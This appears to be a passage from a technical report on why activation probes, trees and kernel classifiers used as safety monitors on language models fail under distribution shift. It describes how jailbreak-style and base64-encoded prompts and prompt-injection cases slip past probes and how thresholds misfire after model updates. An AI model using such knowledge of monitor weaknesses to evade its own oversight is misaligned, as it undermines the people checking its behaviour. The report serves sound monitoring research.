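# How decision trees, kernel methods and linear probes on model activations fail under distribution shift

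## What are these classifiers, and what counts as distribution shift?

A language model splits its input into tokens (words or pieces of words) and computes a long vector of numbers for every token at every layer. The vector for one token at one layer is an *activation*. A *probe* is a small classifier that takes activations as input and predicts something about the text, such as whether a request is harmful or an answer deceptive, while the model itself stays fixed. Researchers first used probes to study what neural networks represent. Developers now also use them as *monitors*, classifiers that run on a deployed model's traffic and flag harmful or deceptive content. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels et al., 2026) describes work behind the probes that Google DeepMind runs on its Gemini models to catch requests for help with cyberattacks. Probes are attractive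 as monitors because they add little computation, since the model already computes the activations.

Probes are used on texts that differ from their training texts, and this difference is called *distribution shift*. Data from the same source as the training set is *in-distribution*, and data from other sources is *out-of-distribution*. Linear probes, decision trees and kernel methods can score about the same in-distribution, because many different rules fit the training data about equally well. But those rules can give different predictions on other data, and each type of classifier extrapolates from the training data differently.

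### How a probe is made

Kramár and colleagues train their probes in the usual way. They run the frozen model over labelled texts, save the activations at a single middle layer, and adjust the probe's parameters to minimise cross-entropy, a loss that grows as the probe gives the correct label a lower probability. The trained probe then scores each new text, and a text is flagged if its score is above a *threshold*, which they choose using validation texts that share no prompts with the training set.

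Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, describe the procedure in more detail. They start from 2,000 harmful and 2,000 benign prompts, average each prompt's activations over its tokens, and rescale every coordinate to mean zero and standard deviation one. (Averaging is one form of *pooling*, the step that turns many tokens into one score.) They hold out a fifth of the prompts to choose the layer and the strength of the penalty on large weights, and fit the probe on the rest. They then use a separate set of benign prompts to set the threshold at the lowest score that at most 1% of them reach. In the first phase of the study that set had 1,000 prompts, so the threshold is near the tenth-highest benign score and depends on about ten prompts.

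### The decision rules

Here $x$ is the pooled activation and $s(x)$ is the classifier's score. A higher score means "more likely positive", where positive is whatever the probe is meant to detect.

**Logistic regression** is the standard linear probe. Its score is a weighted sum of the coordinates plus a constant:

$$s(x) = w^\top x + b$$

The function $1/(1+e^{-s})$ turns the score into a probability. Fitting chooses $w$ and $b$ to minimise cross-entropy, usually with a penalty on large weights. Linear support vector machines and linear discriminant analysis use the same form of score and differ only in how they choose $w$ and $b$, so they are linear probes too.

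**A decision tree** compares one coordinate at a time with a cut-off. At each node an input goes left if $x_j \le t$ and right otherwise, until it lands in a leaf. The score is the fraction of positives among the training examples that landed in the same leaf:

$$s(x) = \sum_m p_m \,\mathbf{1}[x \in R_m]$$

Here $R_m$ is the box-shaped region belonging to leaf $m$ and $p_m$ is its fraction of positives. The tree is fitted greedily. At each node, the algorithm picks the coordinate and cut-off that make the two resulting groups as pure as possible, then repeats this inside each group, according to the *Decision Trees* guide for scikit-learn, a widely used Python library. A common measure of impurity for two classes is $2p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the group's fraction of positives. It is 0.5 for an even mix and 0 for a group with a single label. The search is greedy because finding the best whole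 tree is NP-complete, which in practice means too slow for all but small cases.

**A tree ensemble** combines many trees. A random forest fits each tree to a random sample of the examples and coordinates, then averages the trees' outputs, $s(x) = \frac{1}{B}\sum_b T_b(x)$. Gradient boosting, which the XGBoost library implements, adds trees one at a time and fits each new tree to the remaining errors of the current sum. The score is the final sum.

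**An RBF kernel classifier** scores an input by its similarity to training examples:

$$s(x) = \sum_i \alpha_i y_i \exp\!\left(-\gamma \lVert x - x_i\rVert^2\right) + b$$

Each $x_i$ is a training activation with label $y_i = \pm 1$. The similarity is 1 when $x$ and $x_i$ coincide and falls towards zero as the squared distance between them grows, faster for larger $\gamma$. Many texts write $\gamma = 1/(2\sigma^2)$ and call $\sigma$ the bandwidth, so a large $\gamma$ means a narrow bandwidth. The usual way to fit the weights $\alpha_i$ is a support vector machine, which maximizes the margin between the classes while penalizing training points that fall inside the margin or on the wrong side. Points well clear of the margin get a weight of zero, so scikit-learn's *Support Vector Machines* guide writes the sum over only the remaining points, called "support vectors".

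**Nearest neighbours** requires almost no fitting. The classifier stores the training set and scores $x$ by the share of positives among the $k$ stored activations closest to it. The builder chooses $k$, normally using held-out data.

**A one-hidden-layer network** computes several weighted sums, replaces the negative ones with zero (the ReLU function), and takes a weighted sum of what is left:

$$s(x) = v^\top \mathrm{ReLU}(Wx + c) + d$$

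Gradient descent on cross-entropy fits all the weights together. Unlike logistic regression, this problem is not convex, so the result depends on the random starting values. Kramár and colleagues found that probes trained from different starting values varied a lot, especially nonlinear ones, so they trained many and kept the best.

This report compares linear and nonlinear classifiers that are all shallow, the linear probe most of all, and are applied to the activations of a deep model that has already done most of the processing. The linear and nonlinear groups are not sharply separated. *Beyond Linear Probes* (Oldfield, Torr and colleagues, 2025) describes a polynomial classifier whose first-degree part is exactly the linear probe. The second-degree part adds products of pairs of coordinates, higher degrees add products of more coordinates, and a builder can stop at any degree. For some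 models and some categories of harmful prompt, the extra terms raised accuracy by up to 10% over the linear probe.

The literature often doesn't compare families of classifier under distribution shift, even though it is easy to fit several to the same activations. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) did so on 113 classification tasks, using methods including logistic regression, nearest neighbours, XGBoost and small neural networks. Of these, it tested only logistic regression on shifted data, as a comparison for the method it was studying.

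### Why linear probes became the default

The word "probe" in this sense goes back to Alain and Bengio's *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (2016). They fitted a separate linear classifier to each layer of several image-recognition networks and compared these classifiers to thermometers. They kept the probes' training signal from reaching the network so that measuring the network would not change it.

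Their case for linear probes is that these probes measure how well a flat boundary can separate the classes at each layer. Each layer computes its output from the layer below, so it cannot hold more information about the label than that layer did. But deeper layers arrange the information so that a flat boundary separates the classes better. In ResNet-50, a 50-layer network, the probes' error on ImageNet photographs fell almost steadily with depth, from 0.99 at the input to 0.31 at the last block. A powerful enough classifier would do the rearranging itself and hide the difference between layers. Fitting a linear probe is also a convex problem, so a poor local minimum cannot spoil the measurement.

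In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) measured how well powerful probes can memorise labels. They trained probes on ELMo, an early language model, to label each word with one of 45 part-of-speech tags. They also trained probes on a *control task*, in which each word in the vocabulary is assigned a random tag that stays the same wherever the word occurs. There is no reason for ELMo to encode these random tags, so a probe that does well on the control task must have memorised them. They defined *selectivity* as accuracy on part-of-speech tagging minus accuracy on the control task.

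| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The probes are almost equally accurate on the real task. But the large network learned the random tags almost as well as the real ones, so its 97.3% accuracy is weak evidence about what ELMo encodes. The linear probe also memorised a good deal, reaching 71.2% on random tags. Shrinking the network to ten units recovered much of the selectivity with almost no loss of accuracy, so the problem is capacity rather than nonlinearity itself.

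Pimentel and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, objected that the ideal solution to the control task is pure memorisation, which makes the task rather trivial and not much like language. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) reported that accuracy on the control task dropped substantially when the probes were applied to a model with random weights, so the control score depends on the representation and not only on the probe.

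Others question whether probes should be linear by default. In *A Non-Linear Structural Probe*, White, Pimentel and colleagues (2021) added an RBF kernel to a linear probe that recovers a sentence's syntax tree from the distances between activations. The kernel added no parameters, and the share of correct links in the tree rose in all six languages they tried, from 58.0% to 62.8% in English and from 48.5% to 57.0% in Tamil. Polynomial and sigmoid kernels brought no consistent gain, so the benefit seems specific to the RBF kernel. In *Generalizable Probes for Detecting Factual Correctness in LLMs* (2026), small neural networks beat every linear baseline at detecting correct answers to trivia questions, at every layer of three models, on in-distribution data.

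This debate is mostly about whether the model or the probe deserves credit for a correct answer. Someone running a monitor has little reason to care, provided the answer stays correct on new inputs. Hewitt and Liang tested on held-out sentences from the same collection as their training sentences, so their results don't show which probe holds up better on other data. They do suggest that an expressive probe could fail by memorising which words go with which label, which would leave it no basis for labelling new words.

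### Three kinds of shift

*New subjects or datasets.* The classifier answers the same question about inputs that come from a different dataset or concern different subjects. Kantamneni and colleagues, for instance, trained probes on facts about historical figures and tested them on cartoon characters. *When Benchmarks Lie* (Fomin, 2026) uses a stricter test for detectors of malicious prompts, training on every available dataset except one and testing on the one left out. Under this kind of shift, a classifier can fail by relying on a *spurious feature*, a property that goes with the label in the training data but not in general. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (Tsatsos, 2026) describes earlier work in which probes for malicious inputs relied on instructional phrasing and trigger words. Classifiers that only counted words did as well as the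 probes, and both failed on new distributions.

*Reworded inputs with the same meaning.* The experimenter takes a text with a known label and tries to change only its surface, by paraphrase, translation or an encoding such as base64, so that the correct label stays the same. This is a cleaner test than a new dataset, where subject, style and labelling conventions usually all change together. It is less clean if the rewording also changes something else, as when a translator puts every prompt into the same register.

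*Inputs chosen by a search for errors.* Someone tries many versions of a request and keeps those that the classifier gets wrong. Kramár and colleagues include automated red teaming, a program that searches for prompts the monitor misses, among their tests. A search produces different texts for each classifier, whereas in the other two kinds of shift the new texts don't depend on the classifier. A low error rate on everything tried so far doesn't guarantee a low error rate on what the search finds next.

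Real traffic mixes these kinds of shift. For example, a collection of old jailbreaks (prompts written to get round a model's safeguards) is a new dataset for today's probe, but someone also searched for and kept each prompt because it worked against an earlier target.

### Two ways to fail

The usual measure of a probe is *AUROC*, the chance that a random positive example scores above a random negative one, with ties counted as half. Gao (2026), in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, writes it as

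$$\mathrm{AUROC} = \Pr(S^+ > S^-) + \tfrac{1}{2}\Pr(S^+ = S^-)$$

A perfect ranking gives an AUROC of 1, and guessing gives 0.5. AUROC doesn't depend on a threshold, which makes it convenient for comparing probes. It can mislead anyone about to deploy one, because a high AUROC doesn't show that the chosen threshold will work well.

Suppose two harmful prompts score 3 and 1, and three benign prompts score 2, 0 and −1. Five of the six harmful–benign pairs are in the right order, so AUROC is 0.83. A monitor with a threshold of 2.5 catches one harmful prompt and raises no false alarms. If a shift adds 1 to every score, the order and AUROC stay the same, but one of the three benign prompts now raises a false alarm. If the shift subtracts 1 instead, AUROC is still 0.83, but the monitor catches neither harmful prompt.

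A probe can therefore fail in two ways. It may rank positive cases above negative ones less reliably, which lowers AUROC and can't be fixed by changing the threshold. It may also keep its ranking but have a threshold that is wrong for the new data, so false alarms or missed cases rise while AUROC barely moves. Moving the threshold is, in principle, a simple remedy for this second problem.

Shire and Kim measured an almost pure case of threshold failure. They changed the model under the probe and kept the prompts fixed. This is not one of the three shifts above, but a change in scores affects a threshold the same way whatever caused it. When the instruction-tuned version of Mistral-7B, an open language model, replaced the base version, the false alarm rate rose from 1.01% to 15.12% and detection of harmful prompts rose from 40% to 79%, while AUROC barely changed, from 0.917 to 0.911. A later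 Mistral update had the opposite effect: false alarms fell almost to zero and detection fell from 74% to 37%, with AUROC again almost unchanged. In their main comparison, which covered 18 combinations of update and dataset, false alarms at least doubled in ten and at least halved in one.

The mechanism is close to the one in the toy example. Shire and Kim shifted and stretched the benign scores from before each update to match the mean and spread of the scores after it. This alone reproduced the change in false alarms to within a factor of 1.5 in 57 of 63 cases, and in 17 of the 22 where the rate had really changed.

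Changes in the inputs tend to weaken a classifier's ranking and misplace its threshold at the same time. *Measuring the Wrong Thing* (Luo, Deng and colleagues, 2026) studied a detector of harmful prompts that applies XGBoost to a model's attention weights (how strongly one token draws on others) rather than its activations. On a collection of jailbreak-style prompts, its AUROC fell from 0.985 to 0.850, which many papers would still report as a decent result. But a threshold set on the original benign prompts caught only 3% of the harmful ones. The best threshold for the new data would have caught 25%, so the misplaced threshold explains a good part of the damage and the weakened ranking explains the rest. When both harmful and benign prompts were encoded in base64, AUROC dropped to 0.51, about what random ranking would give.

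A high AUROC can also mislead without any change in the ranking, because it averages over all pairs of examples, while the performance of a monitor limited to 1% or 5% false alarms depends entirely on the few highest-scoring benign cases. Gao tested a probe meant to predict whether an AI agent would obey malicious instructions planted in the data it reads. The probe's AUROC was 0.922, but at the threshold fixed in advance for 5% false alarms, it caught none of the 38 cases in which the agent obeyed. The sample is small, below the study's planned minimum of 40, but zero out of 38 is hard to attribute to chance. Thresholds meant to give 10% false alarms gave 18.7% for one monitor and 20.0% for another. Fomin also found that the best threshold for a single kind of detector ranged from 0.01 to 0.73 across datasets.

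How finely a builder can set the threshold depends on the type of classifier. A tree with eight leaves can output at most eight different scores, so it has at most nine distinct alarm settings, including "always" and "never". A target of 1% false alarms may well fall between two of them. Nearest neighbours with $k = 10$ has eleven possible scores. Linear probes, RBF kernels and small networks produce a continuous range of scores, and a large tree ensemble comes close to one.

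## What does each classifier say about an activation far from its training data?

Near the training data, the labels determine a classifier's score. Farther away there are no labels, so the score depends on its mathematical form. A linear probe's weighted sum keeps growing, a decision tree's leaf keeps its constant value, and a kernel method's similarity to the training points falls toward zero. A small example with two coordinates shows most of the consequences.

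Suppose the positive training examples cluster around $(2,0)$ and the negative ones around $(-2,0)$. The first coordinate carries the label. The second is a nuisance, which might reflect something like the length or formality of the text. Take three classifiers:

- a linear probe with score $x_1 - 0.6\,x_2$ and a threshold of 0
- a tree with one split at $x_1 = 0$, whose right leaf gives a probability of 0.98 and whose left leaf gives 0.02
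- an RBF classifier with bandwidth 1, whose score is the similarity to $(2,0)$ minus the similarity to $(-2,0)$

All three classify the two centres correctly. The table also shows two distant inputs, followed by both centres after every point shifts by −2.5 along the first coordinate.

| Input | Linear score (probability) | Tree probability | RBF score |
|---|---|---|---|
| $(2,0)$, positive centre | 2.0 (0.88) | 0.98 | 1.00 |
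| $(-2,0)$, negative centre | −2.0 (0.12) | 0.02 | −1.00 |
| $(6,0)$ | 6.0 (0.998) | 0.98 | 0.0003 |
| $(2,4)$ | −0.4 (0.40) | 0.98 | 0.0003 |
| $(-0.5,0)$, positive centre after the shift | −0.5 (0.38) | 0.02 | −0.28 |
| $(-4.5,0)$, negative centre after the shift | −4.5 (0.01) | 0.02 | −0.04 |

The example is artificial. Its numbers make each failure easy to see, but they don't measure how often such failures happen on real activations.

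### Linear probes

Moving an input by $\delta$ changes a linear score by $w^\top\delta$, wherever the input started. Going from $(2,0)$ to $(6,0)$ adds 4 to the score and raises the probability from 0.88 to 0.998, though the training data contain nothing near $(6,0)$. The score has no upper limit, so a linear classifier is most confident in regions with no data, as *Deep-RBF Networks Revisited* (2018) points out.

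Moving an input at right angles to $w$ doesn't change its score. For $w = (1, -0.6)$, one such direction is $(0.6, 1)$, so the input $(8,10)$ scores exactly 2, the same as the positive centre, even though it is far from every training example. A linear score measures how far an input is from the boundary, so it can't be used to tell how far the input is from the training data.

The flip at $(2,4)$ comes from the weight on the nuisance coordinate, $x_2$. Both class centres have $x_2 = 0$, but a weight on $x_2$ can still help separate the classes in the training data. Suppose that within each class $x_1$ tends to be 0.6 higher for every unit of $x_2$. Then some of the noise in $x_1$ also appears in $x_2$, and subtracting $0.6\,x_2$ removes it. Linear discriminant analysis gives exactly this ratio of weights. The subtraction helps as long as the two coordinates move together. When $x_2$ rises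 by 4 on its own, the probe still subtracts 2.4, although $x_1$ contains no matching noise, and a positive input scores −0.4.

A stronger penalty on large weights shrinks $w$, so the score grows more slowly. With both weights halved, $(6,0)$ scores 3 and gets a probability of 0.95. But $(2,4)$ is still on the wrong side, at −0.2, because multiplying every weight by the same positive number doesn't move any input across a threshold of 0. A penalty helps with this error only if it shrinks the nuisance weight on $x_2$ more than the weight on $x_1$. It will if $x_2$ barely varies in training, since dropping its weight then reduces accuracy very little. If subtracting a multiple of $x_2$ is useful in training, most of that weight will remain.

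Rescaling every activation to the same length $R$ limits a linear probe's score to at most $\lVert w\rVert R + b$. The probe can still misclassify an activation with high confidence within that limit.

### Trees and tree ensembles

A tree's cut-offs all lie inside the range of the training data, because the usual algorithm tries only the midpoints between neighbouring training values. The outermost leaves therefore extend to infinity, and each gives the same probability throughout. For example, the scikit-learn guide fits a tree to one example of each class, at $(0,0)$ and $(1,1)$. The tree gives $(2,2)$ a probability of 1 for the second class, and it would give $(2000,2000)$ the same probability.

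This explains why the tree gives 0.98 at both $(6,0)$ and $(2,4)$. The tree has no test on $x_2$, so the nuisance doesn't affect it, and here that makes it the best of the three. But the probability it gives these inputs is the fraction of positives among training examples that may be very far away, so its good result isn't evidence that it has learned anything about inputs like these.

The tree's constant score within each leaf also causes the failure after the shift. Both class centres now have a negative $x_1$, so they fall in the left leaf and get the same score, 0.02, and no threshold can separate them. Real classes have some spread, so the failure is less complete. If each class is normally distributed along $x_1$ with a standard deviation of 1, which roughly fits leaves of 0.98 and 0.02, then 31% of the shifted positives are still to the right of the cut-off, and the tree's AUROC falls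 from 0.98 to 0.65. A shift of −1 would have done much less harm, since most of the positives would have stayed to the right of the cut-off.

A deeper tree adds more cut-offs, all still within the training range, and these can make predictions on shifted inputs worse. Suppose one mislabelled positive sits at $x_1 = -3$ among the negatives. A tree grown until every leaf is pure will put a thin box around that point, and any shifted input that lands in the box gets a probability of 1. Limiting the depth or requiring several examples in each leaf prevents this, but the outer leaves still extend indefinitely. The guide suggests starting with a depth of 3 and at least five examples per leaf.

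Averaging many trees can help more, because the cut-offs in a random forest differ from tree to tree. If they are spread evenly between −1 and 1, the shifted positive at −0.5 is to the right of a quarter of them. Its average probability is $0.25 \times 0.98 + 0.75 \times 0.02 = 0.26$, against 0.02 for the shifted negative, so the ranking is correct again. But a shift of −3.5 puts the positive centre below every cut-off, and the two classes tie again. The benefit also depends on the cut-offs being spread out. *Stochastic Threshold Model Trees* (2020) notes that where data are sparse, cut-offs may gather at the midpoint between samples even when a forest combines many trees.

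Averaging also keeps a forest's output within the range of its training values. *Regression-Enhanced Random Forests* (2019) describes this as a serious problem when forecasting quantities such as corn yields, which can go beyond anything in the historical record. The limit does no harm in a classifier, since a probability can't go above 1 anyway, but it is a problem that all inputs past the last cut-off get the same score. Gradient boosting can produce larger scores, but they are also constant past the last cut-off in any direction.

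### RBF classifiers

The input $(6,0)$ is 4 units from the positive centre and 8 from the negative one. With bandwidth 1, its similarities to them are $e^{-8} \approx 0.0003$ and $e^{-32}$, which is practically zero. The input $(2,4)$ is also 4 units from the positive centre, so it gets practically the same score. The kernel depends only on distance, so moving a given distance from a centre reduces the similarity to it equally whether the direction is helpful or irrelevant. Here a single large move reduces the similarity, but in an activation with thousands of coordinates, many small displacements can add up to the same distance.

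As an input moves away from all the stored points, every similarity approaches zero and the score approaches the intercept $b$, which is 0 in the example. If $b$ is above the monitor's threshold, every sufficiently distant input raises an alarm, and if it is below, none does. The builder may not have chosen $b$ with such inputs in mind. A score near $b$ could also serve as a warning that the input is unfamiliar, and *Deep-RBF Networks Revisited* credits Bottou and Vapnik with the name "rejection by lack of data" for this.

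Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, worked out how far is far enough. For two classes and no intercept, the probability is within $\epsilon$ of one half once the distance $r$ to the nearest stored point satisfies

$$r^2 \ge \frac{1}{\gamma}\log\!\left(\frac{\alpha}{\log(1+2\epsilon)}\right)$$

where $\gamma = 1/(2\sigma^2)$ and $\alpha$ is the total absolute weight on the stored points. In the example $\gamma = 0.5$ and $\alpha = 2$, so for $\epsilon = 0.01$ the distance is about 3. Doubling the bandwidth doubles it to about 6. Doubling the weights only raises it to about 3.3, because they enter through a logarithm. So the bandwidth matters much more here than the penalty that limits the weights.

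After the shift of −2.5, the RBF classifier does worse than the tree. The positive centre is now at $-0.5$, which is 1.5 from the old negative centre and 2.5 from the old positive one, so it gets a negative score of −0.28. The negative centre has moved to $-4.5$, away from the training data, so its score is only −0.04. The positive centre now ranks below the negative one, and changing the threshold cannot fix that. For these two points, the reversal begins at a shift of about −2.17. With real, spread-out classes, the reversal would be partial, since some shifted positives would still be closer to the old positives.

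A wider bandwidth can prevent the reversal. With bandwidth 2 the shifted centres score −0.30 and −0.45, which is the correct order, and the order changes at a bandwidth of about 1.7. A very wide kernel makes the classifier almost linear near the data. When $\gamma\lVert x-x_i\rVert^2$ is small, the similarity is approximately $1 - \gamma\lVert x-x_i\rVert^2$. A support vector machine with an intercept chooses weights for which $\sum_i \alpha_i y_i = 0$, so the terms in $\lVert x\rVert^2$ cancel and leave

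$$s(x) \approx \text{constant} + 2\gamma\Big(\sum_i \alpha_i y_i x_i\Big)^{\!\top} x$$

This is a linear probe, which in the example is $4x_1/\sigma^2$ and puts no weight on the nuisance. The approximation eventually breaks down, and far enough from the training data the score fades as before.

At the other extreme, *How isotropic kernels perform on simple invariants* (2020) shows that a support vector machine with a very narrow kernel behaves like a nearest-neighbour rule. Every training point becomes a support vector with the same weight, and the closest one dominates the score. However, the output of an actual nearest-neighbour classifier, like that of a tree, doesn't fade with distance. It gives $(6,0)$ the label of the nearest stored points however far away they are. After the shift, it gives both centres the same negative label because the old negatives are nearest to both.

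The RBF kernel fades with distance, but not every kernel does. A linear kernel produces a linear probe, and a polynomial kernel produces a polynomial. Henning, D'Angelo and Grewe (2021) examined the kernels that correspond to infinitely wide neural networks in *Are Bayesian neural networks intrinsically good at out-of-distribution detection?* They could not relate the ReLU kernel to any measure of distance, and its uncertainty did not follow the data the way the RBF kernel's did. D'Angelo and Henning (2021) note in *On out-of-distribution detection with Bayesian neural networks* that a network with cosine units does have a kernel similar to the RBF one. So knowing that a classifier is a kernel method or a neural network isn't enough to predict how it behaves far from its training data.

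### Polynomials and small neural networks

The polynomial probes of Oldfield and colleagues build each higher-degree term from powers of projections, $\lambda_r (u_r^\top x)^k$. For an input $x = tv$ that moves outward in a fixed direction $v$ as $t$ grows, the degree-$k$ part of the score is $t^k$ times a constant, so the highest degree with a non-zero constant eventually dominates. If that degree is even, the score far enough out has the same sign along $v$ and $-v$, which is an undesirable property for a detector.

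Adding a small quadratic term to the linear probe can change how it classifies inputs far from the training data. The score $x_1 - 0.6x_2 - 0.2x_1^2$ is 1.2 at the positive centre and −2.8 at the negative one, so it classifies both correctly. At $(6,0)$ it is −1.2, so the most extreme positive input is classified as negative. Shifting both centres by +2.5 along $x_1$ gives them the same score, 0.45, and any larger shift in that direction gives the negative centre the higher score.

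Oldfield and colleagues also describe a cascade that happens to avoid part of this problem. It evaluates the linear part first and adds higher terms only if the probability is still close to one half. The linear part gives $(6,0)$ a probability of 0.998, so with most settings the cascade would stop before computing the squared term and would have the linear probe's faults instead.

The score of a ReLU network is linear wherever the set of active (non-zero) hidden units stays the same. There are finitely many such regions, and each is convex. Hein and colleagues use this to prove that a ray from the origin eventually enters one region and stays there, so the score along the ray becomes a straight line. For the one-hidden-layer network of the previous section, the slope of that line in direction $v$ is the sum of $v_i\,(w_i^\top v)$ over the units with $w_i^\top v > 0$, where $w_i$ are unit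 $i$'s input weights and $v_i$ is its output weight. Unless the slope is zero, the score goes to plus or minus infinity and the confidence goes to 1.

So far this resembles a linear probe, but the final slope can have little to do with the slope between the classes. A few examples at the edge of the training data can determine the prediction for everything beyond them. For example, a network could compute $x_1 - 2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - 3)$, perhaps because a few unusual negatives in the training set lay beyond $x_1 = 3$. Its score equals $x_1$ at both class centres but falls once $x_1$ passes 3, reaching 0 at $(6,0)$ and −4 at $(10,0)$.

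ReLU networks also become nearly linear soon after leaving the training range. In *How Neural Networks Extrapolate*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020) trained them on various curved functions and fitted straight lines to their predictions outside that range. The fits always had an $R^2$ above 0.99. For very wide two-layer networks, they proved that the slope approaches its final value with an error that shrinks like $1/t$. They also found that for such a network to extrapolate correctly, the true function must be linear and the training data must cover every direction. The networks did badly when some coordinates had only positive values in training, or when one never varied. A linear model needs less coverage, because any training set that spans the space determines its weights. Activations from a narrow set of prompts may well not cover every direction.

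Networks with other hidden units behave differently far from their training data. Rocha, Dutra and colleagues (2026), in *Exactness at Inference*, fitted $x^2$ on the interval from −3 to 3. Outside that interval, a network of sigmoid units, which level off at both ends, flattened out near 20 on one side and 23 on the other. A network of GELU units, a smooth relative of ReLU that is common in language models, grew without limit on both sides. A single GELU unit grows on only one side, but a trained network usually contains units that grow in each direction.

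The outputs of real networks do not always grow in this way. Rocha and colleagues discuss Kang and others' finding that deep networks with high-dimensional inputs tend to drift towards one constant prediction as inputs become less like the training data. They attribute this partly to normalisation layers, which keep internal values bounded. A one-hidden-layer probe normally has no such layers, so its score does become a straight line, though the line need not be steep. Hein and colleagues treat it as well known that a penalty on the weights reduces excess confidence. The penalty makes the slope smaller but not zero.

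Dey, LeVine and colleagues (2022), in *Deep discriminative to kernel generative modeling*, compared several of these behaviours in two dimensions. They trained classifiers on points inside a square and examined the predicted probabilities over a square twice as wide. Random forests and ReLU networks stayed confident outside the training area. Dey and colleagues then kept the regions these models had learned but replaced the constant or linear functions in them with Gaussian kernels. They also added a small constant to each class's density, so that far from the data the probabilities return to the overall class proportions. The modified versions were much less confident outside the square. Predictions far from the data therefore depend less on how a model divides up the space than on what it computes inside the outermost regions.

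### When every activation moves by the same amount

The last two rows of the table show a special kind of shift, in which every activation moves by the same vector $\delta$. For a linear probe,

$$s(x+\delta) = s(x) + w^\top\delta$$

Every score changes by the same amount, so AUROC stays the same and only the threshold is wrong. In the example, all the scores drop by 2.5. The positive centre falls below the threshold of 0, and moving the threshold to −2.5 restores every original decision. The scores shift equally in any number of dimensions, for any $\delta$, and however $w$ was fitted. With trees, RBF classifiers, polynomials and ReLU networks, the scores may not shift equally, because the effect of $\delta$ depends on the original input.

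The result is a strong argument for linear probes if real shifts are close to a common offset, but the two classes may shift differently. If the positives move by $\delta_+$ and the negatives by $\delta_-$, the gap between the average scores of the classes changes by $w^\top(\delta_+ - \delta_-)$. If only the positives gain 4 on the nuisance coordinate, as might happen when harmful requests start arriving in a new style, the gap shrinks from 4 to 1.6. If they gain 8, the linear probe scores the negative centre above the positive one, while the tree is unaffected.

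Zhang, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Unimodal Shortcuts and Joint Scene-Intent Dependence in Vision-Language Safety Representations*, studied linear probes on the activations of two models that read images and text. The probes flag unsafe requests about photographs. In one test, they replaced or swapped the written requests on benchmarks where the request added nothing to a probe's ranking. The scores still moved by 0.26 to 1.86 standard deviations, and 6% to 32% of the predictions flipped. They explain that any change of input moves the average score along $w$, even if the change is unrelated to the label.

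They then trained probes on one benchmark and applied them to another, with thresholds meant to give 5% false alarms. The actual rate was 1.7% to 13.6% in one direction and 55% to 79.5% in the other. Resetting each threshold using benign examples from the new benchmark brought the rate to between 4.2% and 5.1%, as it had to, because they measured it on the same examples. Detection did not recover, as it would have if the shift had moved every score by the same amount. AUROC on the new benchmark was 0.48 to 0.67, against 0.80 to 0.98 for probes trained there. Even with the best possible threshold, the transferred probes caught on average 7% to 15% of the unsafe cases, while the probes trained on the new benchmark caught 34% to 89%.

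Rankings degrade less in some other settings. Ben-Ami, Cohen and Baskin (2026), in *Have I Seen Enough?*, trained linear probes to detect whether a video model had already seen the footage it needed to answer a question. The probes still ranked cases informatively on benchmark families left out of training. A common offset in the scores would also produce the nearly unchanged AUROC that Shire and Kim measured after model updates.

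Whether moving the threshold is worthwhile depends on how well the scores still rank the inputs. In *What Does a Safety Label Measure?*, Barrios and Barrios (2026) tested the simplest correction, which sets the threshold at the average score of the new inputs and needs no labels, on fourteen models that judge safety directly, without probes. Where AUROC was above 0.70, the correction lowered balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracies on the two classes) by more than one point in only 3 of 43 cases. Below 0.70, it could raise or lower balanced accuracy by several points.

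This correction is exact if all activations shift by the same offset $\delta$ and the share of positives stays the same, because the average score then moves by $w^\top\delta$, just as each individual score does. But a monitor on real traffic may receive a far smaller share of positives than its training set contained. With 1% positives, the average score in the example is −1.96 before any shift, almost at the negative centre, so a threshold there would flag nearly half of all benign inputs.

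## Why does a decision tree depend on the coordinates of the activations?

The tree in the two-coordinate example did well because the classes differed along the first coordinate, so a single split could separate them. Suppose we rotate all the activations by 45 degrees, which puts the class centres at $(1.41, 1.41)$ and $(-1.41, -1.41)$. The centres are still 4 units apart, and if each class has a standard deviation of 1 in every direction, a linear probe still classifies 97.7% of inputs correctly. But the centres are now only 2.83 units apart along each coordinate, so a single split classifies 92.1% correctly. More splits can approximate the slanted boundary with a staircase, but they divide the training data among more leaves.

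With two coordinates this is a nuisance. With thousands it can make a single tree useless.

### What a rotation leaves unchanged

*TabPFN* (2022), which introduced a neural network for small tables, gives a definition that goes back to Ng (2004). A learning algorithm is *rotationally invariant* if its predictions stay the same when the same rotation $Q$ acts on both the training and the test inputs. Logistic regression with an L2 penalty, which charges for the squared length of $w$, has this property because

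$$(Qw)^\top (Qx) = w^\top x \quad\text{and}\quad \lVert Qw\rVert = \lVert w\rVert$$

Every weight vector for the original data therefore has a rotated version that gives the same scores, loss and penalty on the rotated data, so fitting to the rotated data finds the rotated version of the original solution. RBF kernels and nearest-neighbour rules are also invariant, because they use only the distances between activations, which a rotation preserves.

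A linear probe also depends on the coordinates if it is trained with an L1 penalty, which penalizes the sum of the absolute weights. That sum is 1 for the weights $(1, 0)$, but 1.41 after a 45-degree rotation turns them into $(0.71, 0.71)$. The penalty therefore favors directions that use few coordinates, so the probe gives different answers after a rotation.

A decision tree is not invariant to rotations of the activations. After a rotation, a boundary that involved only a few coordinates usually involves many at once, so the tree needs a new set of splits, which may be much worse.

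Rescaling each coordinate separately doesn't affect a tree, because the test $x_j \le t$ is equivalent to $x_j/s_j \le t/s_j$ for any positive scale $s_j$. It does change a penalised linear probe, because a coordinate with larger values needs a smaller weight for the same effect and is therefore penalised less. An RBF classifier can change a great deal. If one of 4,096 coordinates has a standard deviation of 100 and the rest have 1, that coordinate contributes 71% of the average squared distance between two activations, but only 1/4,096 after all coordinates are standardised.

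People often standardise activations before fitting a linear probe, as Shire and Kim did. The standard deviations depend on the choice of axes, so the whole procedure is no longer strictly invariant to that choice. But the probe can still put its weights along any direction, unlike a single split in a decision tree.

### A signal spread over 4,096 coordinates

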